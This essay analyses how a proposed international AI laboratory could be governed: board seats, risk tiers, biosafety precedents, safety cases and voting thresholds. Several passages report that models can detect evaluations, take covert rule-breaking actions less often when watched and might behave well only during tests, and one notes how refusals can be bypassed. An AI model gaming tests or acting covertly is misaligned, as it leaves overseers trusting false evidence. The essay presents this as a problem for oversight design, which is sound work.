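Companies have a strong practical claim to board seats, because they own much of the equipment for frontier AI and employ many of the people who know how to use it. They may also provide much of the money. Going by figures from Libnanews and Telecompaper, private commitments could cover most of the European Future AI Lab's initial funding. Companies that contribute this much will probably expect some say in what the laboratory does. Public AI (2025) also favours a mix of public and private partners for an international frontier laboratory, and takes the aircraft maker Airbus as its model.

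The main objection to giving companies board seats is conflict of interest. A company that rented computing power to the laboratory, or hoped to license models from it, could vote on its own contracts. Petropoulos and colleagues welcome private money but would keep industry leaders, scientists and staff of the European institutions off the main board. They argue that AI is already a political matter, so a board that looked neutral would only open the way to backdoor influence. They would exclude industry leaders even though the legal form they prefer, an EU "joint undertaking", allows private board members.

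Forethought would let companies buy shares without votes. Companies and other later investors could together buy up to 23% of the shares, more than the eight smaller founders would hold combined. The treaty would need to specify what happens to the votes that company shares would otherwise carry. If companies bought the full 23% and those votes were cancelled, the American share of the remaining votes would rise from 52% to about 68%.

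Companies would have influence even without a vote. Forethought wants the project to hire one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. The contractor would then know much more about the models than the board. A company representative could attend meetings to answer questions and leave before the vote, so the board would get the information without the conflict of interest. The board would still need independent experts who could tell whether the answers were right.

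### Should scientists vote?

Diplomats may struggle to judge whether a safety test was sound, and a board that misunderstands the evidence can't make a sensible decision about risk. Giving scientists voting seats would ensure that someone on the board understood the evidence, and would make it harder for governments to ignore an inconvenient finding.

But scientists can't settle how much risk the public should accept in return for a new medicine or a military advantage. Voters can't remove them for getting it wrong, and many AI researchers have worked for the companies whose systems they would be judging.

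A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) on international assessments of AI risk recommends that independent scientists lead an annual report on advanced AI, because they could work faster and in more technical depth than a UN process. It also warns that a purely scientific process under the UN would waste the legitimacy that comes from including every country. Although the paper is about reports rather than decisions, the same reasoning favours letting scientists establish the facts and governments vote on what to do about them.

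Under the proposed treaty against superintelligence, a technical body of experts could change some rules quickly, but the changes would later need the Executive Council's approval to remain in effect. This procedure suits urgent restrictions, when waiting for governments to meet could be dangerous. It would be a poor way to authorise a risky training run, because the run might be over before the governments had considered it.

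If scientists only advise the board, their influence will depend on what they can see and publish. The Mission Alignment Board has the right to publish parts of its audits without interference from management. If advisers can publish in this way, a board that overruled them would have to explain its decision to people outside the board.

### Should states without an AI industry have seats?

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from international security agreements, leaves the balance between global representation and the interests of leading AI nations to future work. Most of the proposals favour the leading nations. Petropoulos and colleagues would give votes only to full members, who would pay substantially more and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive work. Forethought admits that its founding group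 is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but considers it perhaps the only feasible way to achieve meaningful international control. Its plan would set aside 10% of the shares for countries that agreed not to train frontier models, with half divided equally among them and half by population.

One reason to include other states is fairness, since an accident at the laboratory could harm people in countries that had no say in it. Another is that, according to Hausenloy and colleagues, a moratorium on outside development works better the more countries take part. A country with no AI companies today could still host a data centre for someone trying to evade the moratorium, and it has less reason to refuse if it has no voice in the laboratory.

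Such countries may also have other options. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a new Chinese-backed body, suggests that many governments will find an organisation open to any sovereign state more attractive than one that expects members to share certain political values. If the laboratory offered these countries a share of the profits but no vote, they could join a rival that gave them one.

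Opponents of wider membership worry most about security and speed. Every additional government is another possible source of leaks, and a larger board may take longer to agree. The security argument is stronger against giving every country access to the laboratory than against giving every country a vote. Board members need to see test results and safety plans, some of which would be sensitive, but they don't need the model weights or training methods. Hausenloy and colleagues separate broad participation in the moratorium from narrow participation in the research. A few elected seats for states without AI industries would extend that separation to the board, and regional quotas would limit the number of seats so that the board could work quickly.

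## How would the laboratory's work be sorted by risk?

The fullest scheme, in the 2024 CIGI paper by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, sorts AI systems into four tiers by the danger they pose to people around the world. The paper offers the scheme as an illustration for negotiators to adjust.

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Who may build the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | Anyone, unless their own government objects |
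| 2 | Manageable | Anyone with a licence that meets common global standards |
| 3 | Tolerable | Only the joint laboratory, and only for shared global priorities |
| 4 | Unacceptable | Nobody, until adequate safety and control methods exist |

National authorities could issue the tier 2 licences. To get one, a company might have to pass an outside safety evaluation and show that it could protect its model weights from determined hackers.

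Risk here means likelihood multiplied by severity, so even a small chance of an enormous disaster can put a system in tier 4. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would accept a global risk only if the global benefits justified it. They suggest looking at other dangerous industries to help decide how much risk is tolerable. Nuclear plants, for example, typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year. But that limit applies to an accident at one plant, which may release little radiation. The same odds of an AI disaster that killed millions would be far worse, so the board couldn't simply use the same limit.

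A system's tier can change. If safety methods improve, a banned system could move into the laboratory (tier 3), and a laboratory system could move to licensed companies (tier 2). Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to argue for tier 2, and the laboratory's staff might prefer tier 3 because it keeps the work for them.

### One training run, five bodies

Cass-Beggs and colleagues divide the work of running this system among five bodies:

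- The council takes the political decisions. It sets the boundaries between tiers, chooses priorities for joint development and decides on enforcement.
- The commission does the science. It estimates how risky each type of AI system is and updates the estimates as technology and safety methods change.
- The agency writes the licensing standards, accredits national auditors and monitors whether states comply.
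- The laboratory trains and runs the systems that are too risky for licensed companies, and does safety research for everyone.
- The adjudicator hears disputes and recommends remedies to the council.

In an invented example, the laboratory's staff want to train a model that designs antiviral drugs, using more computing power than any licensed company may use. The commission's experts estimate the chance that the project will lead to a global catastrophe, and their answers range from one in ten million to one in 50,000. The council has already decided that any chance above one in a million is unacceptable.

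Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base the decision on the most conservative estimates within a reasonable range. Here the estimate is one in 50,000, so the project falls in tier 4 and cannot start. The staff then remove data on how viruses spread between people, cut the model off from outside networks and add pauses for testing during training. With the revised plan, the commission's highest estimate drops to one in two million, which moves the project to tier 3.

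The laboratory still needs the agency to recommend the run and the council to authorise it, and the expected benefits must justify the remaining risk. If a member state thinks the commission ignored important evidence, it can take the dispute to the adjudicator.

Under the 2024 design, the commission assesses types of system, but the design does not specify who decides which type a particular training run belongs to. The agency is the natural candidate, since it already recommends which runs to authorise. But this classification could decide the outcome for a borderline project.

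### One model, several kinds of decision

The four tiers determine which systems belong in the laboratory. They are much less useful once a system is there, because most of the laboratory's distinctive work would be in tier 3. The board would need a second set of tiers for its own decisions, since different uses of the same model can carry very different risks. For example:

| Decision about one model | What could go wrong | Could the board reverse it? |
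|---|---|---|
| Test it on an isolated computer | Staff misread the results | Usually |
| Train it further | It gains abilities that nobody expected | Yes, if the new version stays contained |
| Connect it to an automated biology laboratory | It makes something dangerous | Only in part |
| Publish its weights | Anyone can copy and modify it | No |

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research, supports sorting work not only by the model used but also by factors such as reversibility, scale, autonomy, and access to physical equipment or sensitive information. A model that seems safe can become dangerous when somebody connects it to unrestricted tools or a purchasing system. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds the question of whether there is a safer alternative, which the board could ask about every proposal. For example, a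 larger model would be hard to justify if a smaller one could answer the same scientific question.

Some proposals for national projects also sort the research itself by risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* suggests a public-private venture in which the leading American companies would agree on safety tiers modelled on those for biology laboratories. Low-risk research would get a green label and go "full steam ahead". The tiers would also help determine which research could stay outside the venture.

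Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2025) also look to biology, using Biosafety Level 4 laboratories as a precedent for both decision-making and working practices. They consider how to prevent leaks of sensitive research details and how the AI laboratory should respond if its work created a global threat.

### How biology laboratories approve dangerous work

Biologists use four levels of containment, with Level 1 the least restrictive, as *Medical Aspects of Biological Warfare* explains. The main American manual bases the level on how infectious a microbe is, how easily it spreads, how severe a disease it causes, where it came from and what scientists plan to do with it. When there is too little data to judge, the manual favours stricter safeguards than may prove necessary, according to *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*.

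At the University of Alabama, a biosafety committee must review and approve all work with biological material before it starts, according to the university's *Project Registration*. The committee requires a recent laboratory inspection, a risk assessment by the biosafety officer and proof that everyone has completed safety training.

The precautions a biology laboratory needs depend on the procedure and the competence of the staff as well as on the microbe. In a draft of its laboratory manual, the World Health Organization (WHO) called it a misconception that a microbe's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. The AI laboratory could easily make a similar mistake by labelling a model "tier 3" and then treating everything done with it as equally risky.

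Biosafety rules are less help in deciding whether an experiment should be done at all. The National Academies' *Workshop Discussion* reports that an editor of the American manual said it remains guidance and is not based on regulations. Research that could be used to cause harm gets even less attention. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that only one of the 27 countries with Level 4 laboratories had a comprehensive national law on overseeing it. In May 2025, however, the United States barred federal funding for defined kinds of dangerous research that make pathogens more harmful or transmissible, and set up risk-based oversight for other life-sciences research.

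### The smallpox precedent

Smallpox research is a better model for the AI laboratory than Level 4 facilities in general, because an international body oversees it. Two laboratories, in Atlanta and Koltsovo, Russia, hold the official stocks of live virus. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes a committee that oversees all research using the live virus and has members from every WHO region. The members serve as individual experts, not national delegates.

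The committee considers the work project by project. In November 2021 it recommended continuing the projects it had already approved and accepting a change to one of them (WHO, 2022). Research on the virus must benefit public health, and WHO member states are entitled to the resulting medicines and vaccines, according to *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024). That is close to CIGI's condition that the laboratory build tier 3 systems only for shared global priorities.

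Governments keep the larger decisions for themselves. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, decides whether the laboratories may keep the virus. It agreed in 2024 that they could, and plans another review by 2029. The experts can't authorise everything on their own. Walgate reported in *Gene manipulation for variola?* that the committee voted to let scientists insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus, but the proposal still needed WHO's approval (Miller, in *7 recommendations on smallpox*).

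WHO also sends inspectors, normally every two years. They visited Atlanta in April and May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction, but asked for a plan to address smaller points (WHO's inspection report). It is encouraging for a joint AI laboratory that the United States and Russia have accepted international oversight of extremely dangerous research. But they accepted it for a virus that had already been eradicated, and neither expects to make much money from the research.

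The experts' advice has limits even here. By 2021 the committee had twice formally advised that research on diagnostic tests and vaccines no longer needed the live virus, but the two laboratories were still using it for the last stage of their diagnostic work. The laboratories also have permanent representatives on the committee, so the people whose research needs approval take part in the discussion. An AI laboratory could hear from its own researchers without making them members of the body that classifies their projects.

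### Where the biology comparison fails

Scientists usually know a good deal about a microbe before they choose a containment level, but the AI laboratory would have to choose one for a model that did not exist yet. The closest biological equivalent to a training run is probably an experiment that gives a virus new properties, and ordinary biosafety rules are least helpful for that kind of work.

Biologists can also learn from small accidents. According to GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, laboratory accidents are frequent but usually have limited consequences. The AI laboratory could study its minor failures too, but they might reveal little about how a much more capable model would behave.

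Physical containment is another weak point in the comparison, because a thief can copy model weights over a network. Biology is beginning to have the same problem. A Swiss laboratory received DNA fragments of the COVID-19 virus on February 4, 2020, and had rebuilt the virus by February 12, twelve days before Switzerland reported its first case. An AI laboratory would therefore have to protect its training methods as well as its finished models, since a rival that learned the methods could train its own model.

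Biosafety levels also stop at four. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its AI Safety Levels loosely on them but set no highest level. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the original 2023 version, in which Level 2 covered early signs of dangerous abilities and Level 3 a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic had not yet defined the higher levels in as much detail. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) warns that an open-ended scale may create a false sense of safety, because it implies that somebody will always find safeguards for the next level. CIGI's tier 4 avoids this by banning systems for which no adequate safeguards exist.

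### Computing power, tests and safety cases

The laboratory could assign work to a risk tier based on how much computing power the work would use, what the model could do in tests, and how good the argument for the model's safety was. Information on each would become available at a different time.

Computing power is the easiest to measure, and the staff can estimate it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to what a model will learn, and a small model trained on hazardous data could belong in a higher tier than a chatbot a thousand times its size. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, tried to allow for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly recommends paying more attention to specialised biological models than to general-purpose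 ones.

Like MAGIC's limit on training runs, any threshold would need frequent revision. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which proposes strict limits on AI development, describes many of its own numbers as guesses and suggests that such details might be better kept outside the treaty, as happened with nuclear inspections. That makes sense for a joint laboratory too, because if every member had to ratify each change to a threshold, the new number would be out of date before it took effect.

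Capability tests give more direct evidence. Testers can ask a model to plan a cyberattack or solve problems that someone making a pathogen would face, then compare the results with what people can do without it. But experts may disagree about what the results mean. In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. By April 2026, *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* was citing new evidence, from that year's International AI Safety Report, of potential risks from AI-enabled biological attacks and hacking. Models had improved in the meantime, so both assessments could have been reasonable when they appeared, but a tier based on the first would have needed changing.

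Testers must also distinguish what a model can do from what it refuses to do. Meta said that its Muse Spark model, released by April 2026, refused 98% of requests related to biological weapons. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Someone who stole the weights could try to train the refusals away. The laboratory would therefore need to test a version without refusals before deciding how dangerous the model was.

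Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which is a more awkward problem. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

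In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were being evaluated, and more when they were less aware of it. A good test result could therefore put a model in too low a tier, and this risk probably grows as models get better at spotting tests. More realistic tests would help, but a high-stakes decision shouldn't depend on a good test result alone.

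Governments have started to develop some tests together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise to check how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with help from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. The joint laboratory would need tests like these, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language. The listed participants did not include the United States or China, whose agreement on test results would matter most.

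A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the antiviral model, the staff might argue that it can't design a more transmissible virus, that it couldn't send a design out of the building if it did, and that monitors would detect an attempt. The reviewers could challenge each claim separately. For example, if tests were the only evidence for the first claim, they could ask whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

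The main advantage of a safety case is that the laboratory has to show why the work is safe, rather than critics having to prove that it is dangerous. But the argument has to be specific enough to be proven wrong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy a score of 50% for how precisely it defined containment measures. For the safety level that applied to Anthropic's latest models, the policy mostly described desired outcomes and gave examples. A safety case that only promised "strong access controls" would be hard to check. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave open whether adequate assurance is technically possible for an unprecedented technology.

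A workable procedure would probably use all three. The laboratory could set a provisional tier from the planned computing power, data and use, then require a safety case before training. If tests during training moved the project up a tier, it would go back to the board. The charter would also need rules for stopping a training run in an emergency.

### Who decides the tier?

If different tiers require different majorities, whoever assigns the tier also chooses the voting rule. On a hypothetical board of 20 states, medium-risk projects need 11 votes and high-risk projects need 15. A training run supported by 12 states would pass if the laboratory classed it as medium-risk but fail if it were classed as high-risk.

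The safeguard disappears if the board can choose the tier by simple majority. The same 12 states could vote to call the project medium-risk and then vote to approve it, even though the eight opponents would have had enough votes to block it as a high-risk project.

Staff could also avoid a higher tier by dividing a project into small steps. Collecting the data, training a modest model and then enlarging it might each look medium-risk, even if the board would have rejected the whole plan. The classifiers would need to consider what a project was meant to produce and rate the combined risk of its steps.

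Giving the decision to independent scientists would make this kind of manoeuvre harder, because they could assign a tier before they knew how each government planned to vote. But a scientific body can become political too. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists politicisation among the key challenges for an international commission on frontier AI. Governments could nominate loyal experts, and the experts might depend on the laboratory for computing power, data or their next job. Several members of the smallpox committee have declared that they work for government agencies, though they serve in a personal capacity.

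Involving governments more closely could make them more willing to accept the findings, but would slow the process. In its 2024 paper on AI risk assessments, the Carnegie Endowment suggests that the UN could produce reports with deep involvement from member states, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, over a cycle of several years. Such reports could inform the boundaries between tiers, but would be far too slow for classifying a training run.

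Another remedy is CIGI's conservative rule, which lets the higher risk estimates prevail when experts disagree. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that it would also give developers a reason to improve the science, because better evidence could narrow the range of estimates and allow more work to proceed. But a single very pessimistic expert could stop everything. They refer to "a reasonable range" of estimates, which would exclude wild ones, but somebody would have to decide which are reasonable. A charter could instead let any three members of a ten-person panel move a project up a tier. This would protect a serious minority view without giving every expert a veto.

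Too much caution can also be dangerous. If the panel put most experiments on dangerous models in the highest tier, the laboratory might be unable to study the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. The panel would need to consider the risk of leaving a question unanswered, especially if companies or countries outside the agreement were building similar systems.

States and laboratory staff should also be able to appeal a project's tier. Under the 2024 design, the adjudicator sends its findings and recommendations to the council, which would be reviewing its own decision if it had chosen the tier. A second panel of experts who took no part in the first classification would be more independent. The project could stay in the higher tier during the appeal, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days so that opponents couldn't delay the project indefinitely.

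If the board keeps the power to overrule the experts, it should need the majority required for the higher tier to move a project to a lower risk tier. In the 20-state example, reclassifying a high-risk run as medium-risk would then take 15 votes, so the 12 supporters could no longer avoid the stricter rule that way.

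## How large a majority should each level of risk require?

CIGI's four tiers determine who may build an AI system, but they don't set how many votes the council needs to authorise one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a plan for an all-American project, links votes to risk most directly. The project's board would decide low-risk, reversible questions, such as whether to adopt a new testing method, by simple majority. It would need a supermajority for decisions that might be impossible to undo, such as letting staff use a newly trained model inside the project.

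The same plan would require staff to present a safety case for each model before the main training run, before fine-tuning, before internal use, and each time the model gained access to more data, systems or computing power. A supermajority of the board would have to agree before work could continue. But that board would consist of technical experts, while a joint laboratory's would consist of governments with competing interests.

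Forethought also proposes two voting thresholds for its international project. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, and major ones, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two thirds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require its Executive Council to reach consensus on every new measure. Consensus might work for a council of two countries, but would be much harder to reach with 35.

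### What does a higher threshold buy?

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that every major voting system is unsatisfactory in some way, because it is hard to allow efficient decisions while protecting each member's legitimate interests. They distinguish decision costs, the time and bargaining needed to get enough states to agree, from exploitation costs, which fall on the states that lose the vote. A higher threshold increases decision costs because more states must agree, and reduces exploitation costs because fewer can be outvoted.

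On a board the size of the IAEA's, with all 35 members voting, the numbers are:

| Rule | Votes needed to approve | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 18 | 18 |
| Two thirds | 24 | 12 |
| Three quarters | 27 | 9 |
| Unanimity | 35 | 1 |

Moving from a simple majority to two thirds means persuading six more governments. Those six may demand the largest concessions, since each knows the project depends on its vote.

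In AI, a majority could exploit one country through technical rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules, with member states voting on updates. A controlling majority could pass an update that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. A joint laboratory's board could similarly set safety conditions that only one member's data centres failed to meet.

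Posner and Sykes predict that similar countries will accept lower voting thresholds, since they are less likely to want opposite things. A laboratory that included both the United States and China would therefore probably need higher thresholds than one made up of American allies.

The right majority also depends on whether anyone can make the losers comply. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models a setting where no outside authority can force a country to follow a collective decision, and finds that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases. Majority rule does better when an organisation takes many decisions, because a government that loses one vote can expect to win others. A joint AI laboratory might take only a few very important decisions each year, which weakens the case for majority rule.

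An outvoted state can also leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those that used majority or weighted voting than in those that required unanimity. The right to leave works as insurance for weak states. In an AI laboratory, though, a departing member could take what its researchers had learned and start a rival project, so the other members would have more reason to use the voting rules to protect a member that might leave.

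Existing organisations raise their voting thresholds when more is at stake. Forethought's review found that the strictest rules usually apply to money, security or changes to the founding treaty. It also traces majority voting to the technical unions of the 19th and early 20th centuries. Governments gave up their vetoes there because the unions had narrow powers and technical experts were more willing than diplomats to accept being outvoted. A risk-based scale would follow the same pattern, with low thresholds for technical matters and higher ones for decisions that could cause a disaster.

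Too much protection can make an organisation less effective. The review also cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations, in which those that decided by consensus scored lower on solving problems.

Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting, which lets states express how much they care about a decision. Members buy votes with credits, and the price rises with the square of the number bought, so one vote costs one credit but three votes cost nine. A state that faced serious harm from one decision could spend heavily on it and save its credits on others. But Posner and Sykes think the system may be too unusual to be adopted soon. Another weakness, particularly in an AI laboratory, is that a state could run out of credits just before the most dangerous proposal came up.

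### The Iran vote under different rules

In June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Two of the 35 members did not vote.

The IAEA ignores abstentions, but a charter could instead require a share of all 35 seats. The same 19 votes would have produced these results:

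| Rule | Needed if abstentions don't count | Result | Needed out of all 35 seats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 12 | Passes | 18 | Passes |
| Two thirds | 15 | Passes | 24 | Fails |
| Three quarters | 17 | Passes | 27 | Fails |
| Simple majority, with a Russian or Chinese veto | 12 | Fails | 18 | Fails |

How the board counts abstentions matters more here than whether it requires two thirds or three quarters. The resolution passes with two votes to spare even under the three-quarters rule if abstentions don't count, but falls five votes short of two thirds if they do.

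Later votes on Iran were similar. In November 2025, a resolution urging Iran to cooperate passed by 19 votes to three, with 12 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Reuters' *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) reports that a June 2026 demand for Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium passed by 21 votes to three, with ten abstentions. Both resolutions would easily have met a requirement of two thirds of the votes cast, but neither received 24 votes.

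The closest case came in September 2026, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* gives the result as 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, which is one vote short of two thirds of all 35 seats. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one member could not vote because it owed the agency money. Under a rule requiring two thirds of the 34 members entitled to vote, 23 votes would have been enough to pass the resolution. A charter that says only "two thirds of the board" would leave members arguing during a crisis over whether to count those who cannot vote.

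These recounts assume that every government would have voted the same way under a different rule, which is doubtful. Some governments that abstained in June 2025 probably knew the resolution would pass without them. If it had needed 24 votes, its sponsors would have pressed them harder, and a few might have agreed. Others might have been glad to defeat it by abstaining.

For risky work at the laboratory, it seems better to measure the majority against all seats rather than only the votes cast. A government that isn't convinced a training run is safe could then abstain without making the run easier to approve. The drawback is that absent members also count as opponents, so poor attendance could stop harmless work.

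### What if governments misjudge the risk?

A voting threshold can guard against mistakes as well as settle conflicts of interest. Suppose all 35 members want to approve safe projects and reject dangerous ones, but the evidence is hard to read. Each member misjudges a project with probability 0.4, independently of the others.

When a project is dangerous, each member votes for it by mistake with probability 0.4. The chance that exactly *k* members do so is C(35, *k*) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6³⁵⁻ᵏ, where C(35, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 35. Adding this up from *k* = 18 to 35 gives the chance that a simple majority approves the project, and starting the sum at 24 or 27 gives the chance of approval under the higher thresholds. A safe project fails under the two-thirds rule whenever at least 12 members vote against it by mistake.

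| Rule | Chance of approving a dangerous project | Chance of rejecting a safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (18 votes) | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Two thirds (24 votes) | 0.06% | 80.5% |
| Three quarters (27 votes) | 0.0009% | 97.4% |

The two-thirds rule approves about one in 1,700 dangerous projects, but it rejects four out of five safe ones. Requiring repeated votes would block even more safe projects. If a safe project had to win a two-thirds majority at each of three checkpoints, and the errors at each were unrelated, it would pass all three less than 1% of the time.

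Whether a larger majority is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous project would do. Suppose that out of every 100 proposals, ten are dangerous and 90 are safe. Moving from a simple majority to two thirds would prevent about 1.1 dangerous approvals but block about 62 safe projects. That is worthwhile only if one dangerous project does more harm than about 55 safe ones do good. Moving from two thirds to three quarters would block another 15 safe projects and prevent very few further dangerous approvals. To justify that, a dangerous project would have to do about 2,600 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

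This is probably the best argument for matching the majority to the risk. A simple majority is enough if the worst likely outcome is a wasted month of computing time, but if a mistake could kill millions of people, two thirds is easy to justify and three quarters may be too. The exact ratios depend on the invented numbers, but a charter could use the same method with better estimates.

Better evidence would do more good than a higher threshold, which blocks more dangerous projects but also rejects more safe ones. If each member's chance of error fell from 0.4 to 0.2, a board using the two-thirds rule would reject only 3.4% of safe projects and would almost never approve a dangerous one. Even a simple majority would approve only about three in 100,000 dangerous projects. Spending money on independent tests and expert advice could therefore make the laboratory both safer and faster.

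All of these results assume that members make their mistakes independently, but governments don't. *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists the states that supported the June 2025 resolution. They include ten NATO members, as well as Australia, Japan and South Korea, which also have defence treaties with the United States. Russia and China voted against that resolution and the later ones. They also cast the only two votes against a June 2024 resolution, which passed with 20 votes in favour and 12 abstentions, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. Allies may reach the same view separately from the same evidence, but they also share intelligence and do each other favours, so the 13 allied votes aren't independent.

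In an extreme version, the 35 members form five blocs of seven, every member votes with its bloc, and each bloc is wrong with probability 0.4. A simple majority then requires three blocs, and a two-thirds majority requires four.

| Rule | Dangerous project approved, 35 independent members | Dangerous project approved, five blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| Two thirds | 0.06% | 8.7% |
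| Three quarters | 0.0009% | 8.7% |

Under the two-thirds rule, voting in blocs makes a dangerous approval almost 150 times as likely. Raising the threshold to three quarters adds no protection against bloc voting, because four blocs have 28 votes, which is enough under either rule.

The members could also all be wrong for the same reason. If a model detected the laboratory's tests and behaved well only during them, every government would see the same reassuring results. Requiring 27 votes instead of 18 would hardly help if all 35 members relied on the same report. The board might do better to ask for a second assessment from a team that had designed its own tests and hadn't seen the first team's conclusions.

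### Why should stopping be easier than starting?

A high threshold prevents mistakes only when the vote is about doing something risky. When 24 of 35 votes are needed to start a project, the board almost never approves a dangerous one. But if it also takes 24 votes to shut down a dangerous model, and each member again has a 0.4 chance of misjudging it, the board fails to stop it 80.5% of the time.

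If 12 votes were enough to halt the model, the board would leave a dangerous one running only 0.06% of the time, but it would halt a safe one 80.5% of the time. That many false alarms may be acceptable, because a false alarm about an experiment usually loses days or weeks of work, while a missed danger could do far more harm. When all 35 members vote, letting 12 stop the work is the same as requiring 24 to continue it.

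The June 2025 resolution on Iran was closer to a decision to stop than a decision to start. If the board had needed 24 votes to find a member in violation, the resolution would have failed, even though supporters outnumbered opponents by more than six to one. Applying the laboratory's highest threshold to every important decision would therefore be a mistake, because a high threshold protects the public when the board votes on approving a dangerous experiment, but not when it votes on whether somebody has broken the rules.

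Even 12 votes may take too long to collect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. They would contact one designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Keeping the run paused would require a written justification, perhaps within an hour, and then approval from increasingly senior people. The board would make the final decision, and resuming the run would require a new safety case and probably a supermajority.

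The precedent is Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. A car worker rarely gains from stopping the line by mistake, but a researcher from a rival country might halt the laboratory's work deliberately. The American plan notes the danger of sabotage and includes a weaker version, in which staff could only request a pause, with a short deadline for a reply. Which version is safer depends on how quickly a dangerous model could do damage, and nobody knows that yet.

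*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes a similar distinction. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve a monitored training run in writing before it began, while the treaty's technical body could pause a run without their approval. However, any member of the Executive Council may veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses. Taken literally, the draft would let either government overrule an order to pause its own training run, which would defeat much of the purpose of the power to pause.

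The World Trade Organization avoids this problem because, in Forethought's account, the final decision in a trade dispute takes effect automatically unless there is a consensus against it. The losing country can't block the decision alone, because it would have to persuade everyone else, including the country that won. A joint laboratory could similarly keep a halt in place unless a large majority voted to lift it.

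For a 35-member board, an illustrative set of rules might look like this:

| Decision | Votes needed, out of all 35 seats |
|---|---|
| Adopt a new testing method | 18 |
| Train a new model in CIGI's tier 3 | 24 |
| Connect the model to outside networks or equipment | 24 |
| Publish the model's weights | 27 |
| Halt any of this work, where that is still possible | 12 |
| Resume after a halt | 24 |

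Publishing weights has the highest threshold because nobody can reverse it. The halt needs so few votes that twelve governments that wanted the laboratory to fall behind their own companies could misuse it to stop every project in turn. The charter could require specific evidence for a halt and an independent expert assessment published within, say, 30 days. But work shouldn't resume automatically when the deadline passes, because then someone could restart a dangerous project just by delaying the assessment.

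Some halts would also be dangerous. If the laboratory used one model to monitor others, switching it off could leave them unmonitored. A safety case should therefore describe how to stop the work as well as how to run it. Some actions reduce risk, such as repairing a security flaw or moving model weights to a safer building. Approving these should require a simple majority at most, even when they concern the most dangerous models.

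High thresholds would be more practical if the board didn't have to vote on every detail. Under the proposed superintelligence treaty, the technical body would approve a set of small changes to a training run in advance, and staff would only have to report each change when they made it. A board could do the same and require 24 votes only for changes that affected the risk.

### What if votes have different weights?

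All the examples so far give each state one vote. According to Forethought's review, about 20% of post-war international organisations used weighted voting, 45% used majority voting and 35% required unanimity. Weighted voting makes it easier to recruit powerful members, but it increases the risk that they will exploit the others. With weighted votes, a percentage threshold can give one country control without naming it.

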